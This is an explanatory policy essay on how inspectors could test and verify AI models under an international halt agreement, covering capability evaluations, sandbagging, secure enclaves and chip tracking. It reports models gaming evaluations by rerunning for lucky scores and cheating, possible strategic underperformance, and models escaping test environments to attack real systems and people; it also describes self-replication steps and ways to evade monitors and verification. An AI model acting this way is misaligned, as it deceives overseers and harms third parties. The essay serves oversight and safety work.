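Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. The full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which the shorter summary reports as no improvement.

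Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Their reasoning shows that this was deliberate, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's staff had to check everything by hand, and an inspector would have to do the same.

Newer models soon made the test less useful. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, though it still fell short of the original. To test invention again, Epoch needs another human discovery that isn't in the next models' training data. A halt agreement would make such discoveries scarce, since it would forbid the research that produces them.

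The experiment also used so little compute that monitoring under a halt could miss it. If the chips were H100s running at half their peak speed, 3,000 GPU-hours would come to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft doesn't require anyone to report a run that small, and sixteen H100s could finish it in eight days. A secret group with a good enough AI researcher could do this kind of work on an unmonitored cluster.

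Other tests support the same conclusion as Epoch's. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every technique that succeeded resembled something already in the literature. In a test by the Princeton project CRUX, described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), AI agents wrote up research on questions that human scientists had studied but not yet published on. The scientists graded the agents' papers and rejected them.

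METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. These findings are compatible with the failures in Epoch's test, because Epoch tested AI working alone and METR studied AI working with some of the best researchers in the world. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. If negotiators had chosen full success on InnovationEval as their trigger, a company could have doubled its rate of progress without setting it off.

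### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model starts with limited access and must reach a target without human help.

"The Last Ones" is a 32-step cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

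AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. This took five months and the help of the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many best practices in cyber defence. Designers deliberately left a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

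GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. It is still about as clear as a capability test result gets. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, and a model can't produce a break-in by deliberately underperforming.

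A success can still mislead, because a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Testers have to read the records of successful runs before they accept the score, much as Epoch did. This is tedious, but easier than finding out why a model failed.

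### Self-copying and long tasks

An AI that fully passed a test of copying itself would have escaped, so testers break the job into parts. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides it into obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a secure system, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. Given ten tries at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the families, and on 9 families in their hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping its copies running.

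Those results are now very old for this field, and they don't show whether a model that can do each part could complete the whole sequence. Evaluators could test this inside a sealed imitation of the internet, but it would need convincing banks, cloud companies and identity checks.

METR measures how well AI works alone by the length of the tasks it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

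According to AISI, METR's results imply that the horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would become about 35 hours in a year. If three experts each completed 50 tasks of that length, the human comparison alone would take more than 5,000 hours of skilled work, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

### How much warning each test gave

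A halt agreement needs tests that show when models are getting close to a dangerous capability. A test can't do this if one model scores zero and the next gets a perfect score.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 averages 16 of 32 steps | Mythos Preview averages 22 and finishes 3 of 10 attempts | Gradual, if testers count steps |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeds | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in every completed run | No intermediate result |
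| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol solves 17% | GPT-6 Astra solves 39% | Gradual |
| InnovationEval | 2% and 15% of the human gain | No model has fully succeeded | Not yet known |

OpenAI gave trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. Models therefore went from constant failure to constant success in at most 20 weeks, and less in practice because GPT-6 Astra came in between. The Zero Energy range took longer than that to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

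A test that counts only complete success is likely to show sudden jumps, because a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in about 72%.

Tests with several levels of difficulty give better warning of an approaching capability. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which made no progress on Zero Energy, already solved 14% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any elite tasks. An inspector with the GPT-5.6 Sol figures would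 have known in the summer that the model had some of the necessary skills, but would not have known that its successor would beat a hardened network every time.

Forecasts based on trends have also underestimated the pace of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

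### What a failed test proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of task with probability *p*. The chance that it fails *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures, at 95% confidence, a tester solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a model fails all *n* tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, since ln 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 6% after 50 failures in 50 tasks and about 1% after 300 failures in 300 tasks.

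A success rate of 1% may be too high when attempts are cheap. A criminal who ran the model 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Those 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Small samples can also miss abilities that aren't rare. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, a tester who made only five attempts would have had a 17% chance of seeing no successes.

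The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the ability in question. Fifty attempts at one puzzle give little evidence of hacking ability in general. The formula also assumes that the model is trying as hard as it can with suitable tools. If a bug in the testers' software makes the model lose track of its earlier work, it may fail all fifty tasks for that reason, and another fifty would add almost no information. The same is true if the model is failing on purpose.

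An inspector mainly wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed inspection is dangerous. This depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a prohibited capability, and a test catches 80% of those models and correctly clears 95% of the others. The test would clear 20 of the 100 capable models and 855 of the 900 others. Of the 875 cleared models, 20 would therefore have the prohibited capability, or about 2.3%.

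| Capable models in the group | Capable models the test catches | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 39% |

If each model that inspectors cleared had a 2.3% risk of being capable, the chance that at least one of fifty cleared models was capable would be about 69%. The risk also grows as better algorithms raise the share of models that are capable, even if the test stays equally accurate.

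False alarms also matter to diplomats. In the first case, 45 of the 125 flagged models are harmless, so more than a third of the companies that had to stop would have a legitimate complaint.

All these figures depend on the share of capable models that the test catches. Nobody can measure that share directly for an ability that no known model has, and testers can't learn that they missed an ability unless someone later discovers it.

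### Poor elicitation and later improvements

The simplest reason for a missed capability is that the testers did a poor job. A model works inside a harness, the program that feeds it information, runs its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. MINT Research describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a series of reasoning problems. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. The model scored 13.3%, and nothing in that score indicated a problem. With a new harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3% while writing only a sixth as much text.

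Test results also depend on how much work testers let a model do. AISI based its 4.7-month estimate on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, it let some models use 100 million. A government that wanted to misuse a model would not keep to the testers' limit, so tests for a halt agreement should allow at least as many tokens as a determined adversary could afford, though inspectors with a dozen models to test may not have the money for this.

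A correct result can also go out of date. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it.

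### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the developer or the model, whereas poor elicitation is an honest mistake. A developer has a clear motive to sandbag under a halt agreement, because a low score lets it continue development. A model's motives are more speculative. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions researchers' concerns that a model might underperform so that its developer will release it, or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

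METR looked for strategic underperformance in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating, so it could catch some misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model also made METR more confident in the results.

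This worked because the developer cooperated and the model wrote out its reasoning in readable language. Neither is certain to continue. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such reasoning, and that competition may push developers towards designs without it. It also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software used to test them, which would give a badly motivated model a chance to interfere.

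Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### Suspecting a test and underperforming on it

Much of the recent worry is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested 10 to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

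By late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation examines how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will sabotage a task or deceive its user.

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested. This is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, because a model that behaves well in what it identifies as a test may behave differently elsewhere. It is a smaller problem for capability tests, just as students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. For the result to be falsely low, the model must also fail deliberately and leave no evidence of this in its reasoning or its pattern of answers.

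In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting that models suspect they are being tested but not showing how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each audit. In 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, the judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The awareness therefore seems to affect behaviour, but Anthropic did not report how large the effects were or whether they made the model's behaviour better or worse.

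An accident at AISI shows that a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily hold back. During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were part of the test, and went ahead with the attack. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

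In that case, the belief that nothing was real removed a restraint. If this is common, test awareness could raise scores on dangerous tasks as well as lower them. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to investigate low scores from Mythos 5.2, but not evidence that the model has underperformed on any capability test.

### How well the remedies work

Further training is the most promising way to uncover a capability that a model is holding back. Testers show the model correct solutions to similar tasks and train it to produce them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train some of five models to underperform and another team try to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably during the experiment. Afterwards, the researchers found that training on even a single correct solution consistently restored the underperforming models'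 full performance.

The same training sometimes improved the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to punish deception. A halt agreement could avoid it by judging models on what they can do after a fixed amount of extra training, whether or not they had been sandbagging. Rivals have to worry about that level of ability because the developer's government could do the same training in secret.

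But those researchers had hidden a known ability in each model and had correct solutions to train the model on. Inspectors would have no such solutions for a discovery that nobody has made. Further training should therefore work better for hacking exercises than for tests of scientific invention, and it may not work on a model capable enough to resist it. Inspectors would also need the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the training for them.

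Access to a model's internals is also useful because it may show that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research (2026) argues that testers need more than a model's outputs now that models can tell testing from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic's 43% figure shows that developers can already make such measurements, but they are much less able to say what the results imply. Taylor and colleagues found internal methods promising but not yet dependable, and no one has shown that these methods could establish that a model isn't hiding an ability.

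A safety margin works even if nobody knows why a model scored low. The agreement sets the trigger well below the dangerous level, so a modest underestimate does no harm. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Under its policy, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Early tests didn't prove that Astra could do this, but OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the possibility and strengthened its safeguards. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported the Critical rating. The precaution was right, though OpenAI had written the threshold itself and could decide how to respond.

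Choosing the size of a margin is harder. Suppose negotiators in November 2025 had set a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous task length, two doublings below it. At AISI's estimate of eight months per doubling, they would have expected 16 months of warning. At the February estimate of 4.7 months, they would have had about nine, and even less with the models that followed. On the ARC test, a better harness nearly tripled the score, so a twofold margin would not have been enough.

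A second test helps most when it differs from the first. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 models, a model that passes one test has a 2.3% chance of having the prohibited capability. Passing a second test of the same quality would cut that chance to about 0.5% if the two tests missed capable models for unrelated reasons. If the second test had all the same weaknesses as the first, the chance would stay above 2%. Two teams with their own tasks and harnesses would therefore reduce the risk much more than one team running its test twice.

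Testing also often requires capacity that may be unavailable when inspectors need it. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years, which shows that a well-funded body can test regularly. But after the July accident, it stopped its most dangerous hacking tests until it had restricted internet access and set up live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. If a halt agreement had relied on those tests, models would have gone unexamined for weeks, and the parties would have had to decide whether training could continue in the meantime.

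Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under a halt agreement, a clearance would then apply to one set of weights with one set of tools, and any further training would cancel it. They also define four levels of assurance for audits of companies that have agreed to give auditors access. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

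## How an inspector could test another country's model

AISI and METR can test a company's model because the company cooperates. Inspectors under a halt agreement would face a developer that may want to deceive them and a government that may help.

Suppose American inspectors want to test a new Chinese model. They first have to learn that it exists and get access to it. They then have to make sure it is the model the company trained and uses, run the test, and report a result that China will accept. China will want to be certain the inspectors don't leave with the weights, and the Americans won't want China to see their test questions.

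In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the test effective. They regard security as a set of mostly narrow technical problems and effectiveness as a long-term scientific problem.

### Declarations and access

A developer first declares which chips it has and what it has used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the declaration would include the model's weights, training data and code. These are the developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would not read them directly. Hardware that both sides trust would check them and release only the conclusions.

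An inspector without special access could buy a subscription to a company's chatbot, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss every model the company keeps to itself. A dishonest company might also recognise the inspector's questions or internet address and fake the answers.

Some tests, such as those that involve further training, require the model's weights, which companies rarely hand over. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no outside tester that had received an unencrypted copy of a leading model solely so that the tester could keep its questions secret.

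Testers usually keep their questions secret to prevent inflated scores. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam. Under a halt agreement, the company instead wants a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them and perform normally on everything else.

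### Checking that it is the right model

Inspectors can identify a model by its cryptographic hash, a short string (often 64 characters) that a standard program computes from the model's file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string.

The Chinese company could therefore give inspectors the hash of its finished model without revealing anything about how the model works. When the test begins, a program calculates the hash of the weights on the test machine. If the two hashes match, the company has not swapped in a weaker model since its declaration. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a system that relies on such hashes throughout.

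A matching hash doesn't help if the company declared the wrong model. Inspectors also have to connect the hash to the training run and to the chips that serve users. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of the training and checking that the last part ends in the declared weights. Secure chips in the company's data centres could report the hash of whatever model they run. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so the agreement could also limit the size of those changes.

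Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only part of it. Suppose the company divides a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP into 10,000 segments and saves the state of the model between them. If it falsified 1% of the segments, rerunning 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false segment. This would take 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about three weeks on sixteen H100s.

But a company that falsified only one segment, perhaps to teach the model to fail certain tests, would escape detection 97% of the time. Inspectors should therefore always rerun the final segments and the post-training, where such tampering would be most useful to the company. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might also fabricate convincing records of training that never took place, which would take further checks to detect.

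Rounding errors cause another difficulty. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result depends on details such as the order of addition. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore give slightly different outputs. If inspectors have to tolerate small differences, a cheat can hide messages or extra computation in them.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are not random in most current software for running models. If the operator records the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handled at once, someone else can reproduce the output exactly. An inspector can then check whether a rerun matches. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, did this on ordinary processors with a program that imitated several kinds of Nvidia chip. So far, this applies to using a model rather than training it, and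 the complete model that Cankaya reproduced had only four billion weights.

An inspector can also rerun only part of the model. In the method from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the operator records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model, and a customer recalculates a chosen block in secure hardware. If the operator has substituted another model, the numbers will not match.

### Secret questions for a secret model

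Secure hardware could let inspectors test a model without either side seeing the other's material. The test would run in an enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a record of the software it is running. Both governments could check this record before sending anything. China would then send the encrypted weights and the United States the encrypted questions, and the enclave would release only the result.

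In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test of a company's confidential model. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software managed the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

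The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, but negotiating a test takes much longer than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) describes a rehearsal with an old public model and five questions. It took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilot.

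A rival government would have good reason to reject the 2026 arrangement. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, and its systems helped sign and verify the record of the software. AVERI also accepted that some of Google's code would remain closed to inspection. An enclave's contents stay secret only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. These were all American companies, so China would have to trust that the US government could not make them cooperate.

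Governments might also break into the chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. In March 2026, MIRI still thought that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A test centre would need far fewer secure chips, and 64 of them would cost about $2 million at the same price. But those chips would protect only the test. The company's data centres would also need trustworthy hardware to prove that the model in use is the one that was tested.

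The pilot also used one of the easiest kinds of test, in which a model responds to fixed prompts. Testing a model's ability to hack or do AI research requires tools, a simulated network and possibly days of work. Both governments would have to approve every program involved, and each program might contain a way to leak secrets. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on confidential testing, but it intends the results to inform voluntary standards, a much easier setting than an inspection between rivals.

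### Test sites under joint control

For more complicated tests, Scher and Thiergart suggest putting inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral one that the parties build, maintain and guard together.

Baker and colleagues describe how rivals could divide control of a test. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, so they would know that the test was genuine. China would control the surrounding room, where it could block radio signals, supervise the operators, search people as they left and limit how much data went out.

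A limit on outgoing data protects the weights very well. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. If only one megabyte could leave each day, smuggling out the whole model would take more than 2,700 years. But a megabyte can hold a long book, and a valuable training method might fit on a few pages. China would therefore want to check both the amount and the content of the data leaving the site.

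Such a site would take time to design and build. The quickest alternative is for inspectors to watch the company's own researchers run the tests. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could arrange this in less than a year. But the inspectors would need enough access to be sure the researchers were testing the right model, and that access could expose secrets.

### Keeping the model inside the test

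Inspectors would have to give a possibly dangerous model dangerous tasks, often with its safeguards switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The models did this to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs, according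 to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Two rival governments would probably misunderstand each other more often than a company and its contractor. A joint site should therefore have no physical connection to the internet, and each side should check this independently before every test. The agreement should also state who is responsible if a Chinese model attacks an American company from a site that both governments run.

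Monitoring would add some protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Detecting an escape attempt is harder in an enclave, because the encryption that hides the test from both governments also hides the attempt. The governments could approve an automated monitor beforehand and allow it to stop the test without releasing the details. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also shut down if the model altered the software around it, because that software would no longer match the signed record. But this shutdown would not stop a model that left the software alone and misused a connection it already had.

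### A result both governments accept

Suppose the inspectors report that the Chinese model has a prohibited capability. China will ask to see the test questions. If the inspectors share them, Chinese companies can prepare their next models for the same test. If the inspectors refuse, China can claim that the test was rigged.

The inspectors could also give China a hash of their questions and scoring program before the test. If China disputed the result, a neutral panel could examine the originals and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them. The panel would still have to decide whether the test was fair. Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

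The safest result to release is a simple pass or fail, since it reveals almost nothing about the model. But it doesn't show whether the model cheated or the testers' software broke down, and the records that would show this may contain dangerous instructions or commercial secrets.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could jointly build an AI "evaluations bot" to do this work and release only its conclusions. The bot could run repeated experiments on the model and train it further, tasks that neither government would want to leave to the other's staff. But both governments would have to trust the bot, and it would have to resist manipulation by the model it was testing.

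### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the developer admits to having | Usable now | Worth little unless someone checks it |
| Hash of the weights | Whether the model has changed | Usable now; in 2024, linking training, test and use was one to four years away | Very cheap, but any update requires a new hash |
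| Rerunning declared work | Whether records and outputs are genuine | Exact for the use of small models in 2026 | Repeats part of the computation on trusted chips |
| Enclave | A result without revealing weights or questions | First test of a confidential company model in 2026, on one chip | Under 5% slower, but possibly vulnerable to states |
| Joint test site | A result from a long or complex test | Needs further research | Shared construction, guards and supervision |
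| Inspectors on site | Whether the reported test took place | Under a year, by a 2024 estimate | May expose secrets |

The main studies of verification are more optimistic about checking how a country uses its chips than about measuring what its models can do. Harack and colleagues think that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate takes into account that developers might spread a training run over many small sites. They treat model evaluation separately and list sandbagging among its open-ended challenges.

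Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to check large-scale chip use. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues don't specify which test results should count as dangerous. But the same equipment could run many tests, so governments could start building it before they agreed on a threshold.

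Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about the tests themselves, suggesting that for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out a model's full ability. In its 2026 summary of their study, MIRI adds that capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators can test them, though a halt might give evaluators time to catch up.

Even the best outside audits today depend heavily on the developer's honesty, because auditors rely largely on information from the company. These audits reach only AAL-1, the first of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define. The researchers recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the whole company as well as its models.

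A halt agreement between rivals would need something closer to the deception-proof top level, AAL-4. Even that might not be enough, because Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies. A government can also pressure employees to lie, and its intelligence services can help forge records.

### Models that nobody declares

Inspectors can test only the models they are given. A government that wanted to cheat would submit its legal models and hide the illegal one.

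Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose a test catches 80% of models with a prohibited capability, but inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a secret project. The cheat will choose secrecy, so the overall chance of detection will be 20%, even if the test is improved to catch 95% of such models.

Finding a secret model mostly means finding the chips that trained it. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from factory to destruction to check that nobody is assembling them into a hidden cluster. Chips could also report their own location, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced government could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the report.

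A government could also do forbidden work on chips it has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect this with a monitor connected to a current sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The monitor learned the current's pattern during permitted work and raised an alarm when it changed. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to filter them.

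A dishonest operator could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise these recordings closely.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Satellites and spies belong to the first group. A challenge inspection belongs to the second because the host must let inspectors in, and MIRI's draft lets the United States and China veto such an inspection.

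Intelligence agencies might also notice the effects of a powerful secret model, such as sudden automation in part of the economy. But Scher and Thiergart point out that two of its most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, would be hard to see from outside. They propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and having inspectors interview AI researchers in neutral places where they can speak privately. Governments could introduce both measures within a year. How well the measures work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

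Small projects are especially hard to find. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods could miss a group secretly improving an existing model with only sixteen chips.

If inspectors find a secret model, testing becomes useful again. A compute limit may already make the model illegal, but other governments will want to know how dangerous it is before they decide how to respond. Inspectors would need to secure the weights before testing, because the owner could otherwise copy them elsewhere or delete them.

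## What the comparison with nuclear inspection supports

Governments have looked for each other's secret nuclear weapons projects for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Its accounting, monitoring and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards, cover more than 700 declared facilities. Designers of halt agreements, including Miotti and MIRI's drafters, often use the agency as a model. The comparison supports counting chips and computation fairly well, but it supports capability tests much less.

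### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is a model safeguards agreement for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It requires each government to begin by declaring what it has. The government sets up its own accounting system, describes the design of its facilities and reports how much nuclear material they hold. IAEA inspectors then check the reports with their own measurements.

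The agency divides facilities into areas small enough to track what goes in and out. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Receipts include anything produced on site, and shipments include recorded losses. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and then measures 114 kg in stock, 6 kg are unaccounted for.

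A gap in the material balance doesn't prove a theft. At a site that holds only sealed fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero because inspectors can count them, but a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder can't measure its stock exactly. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists an expected error of about 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants and 1% for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium, 1% is 8 kg, so a gap of 6 kg is within the expected error. If somebody did steal 8 kg, inspectors using a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the theft from the balance about 26% of the time.

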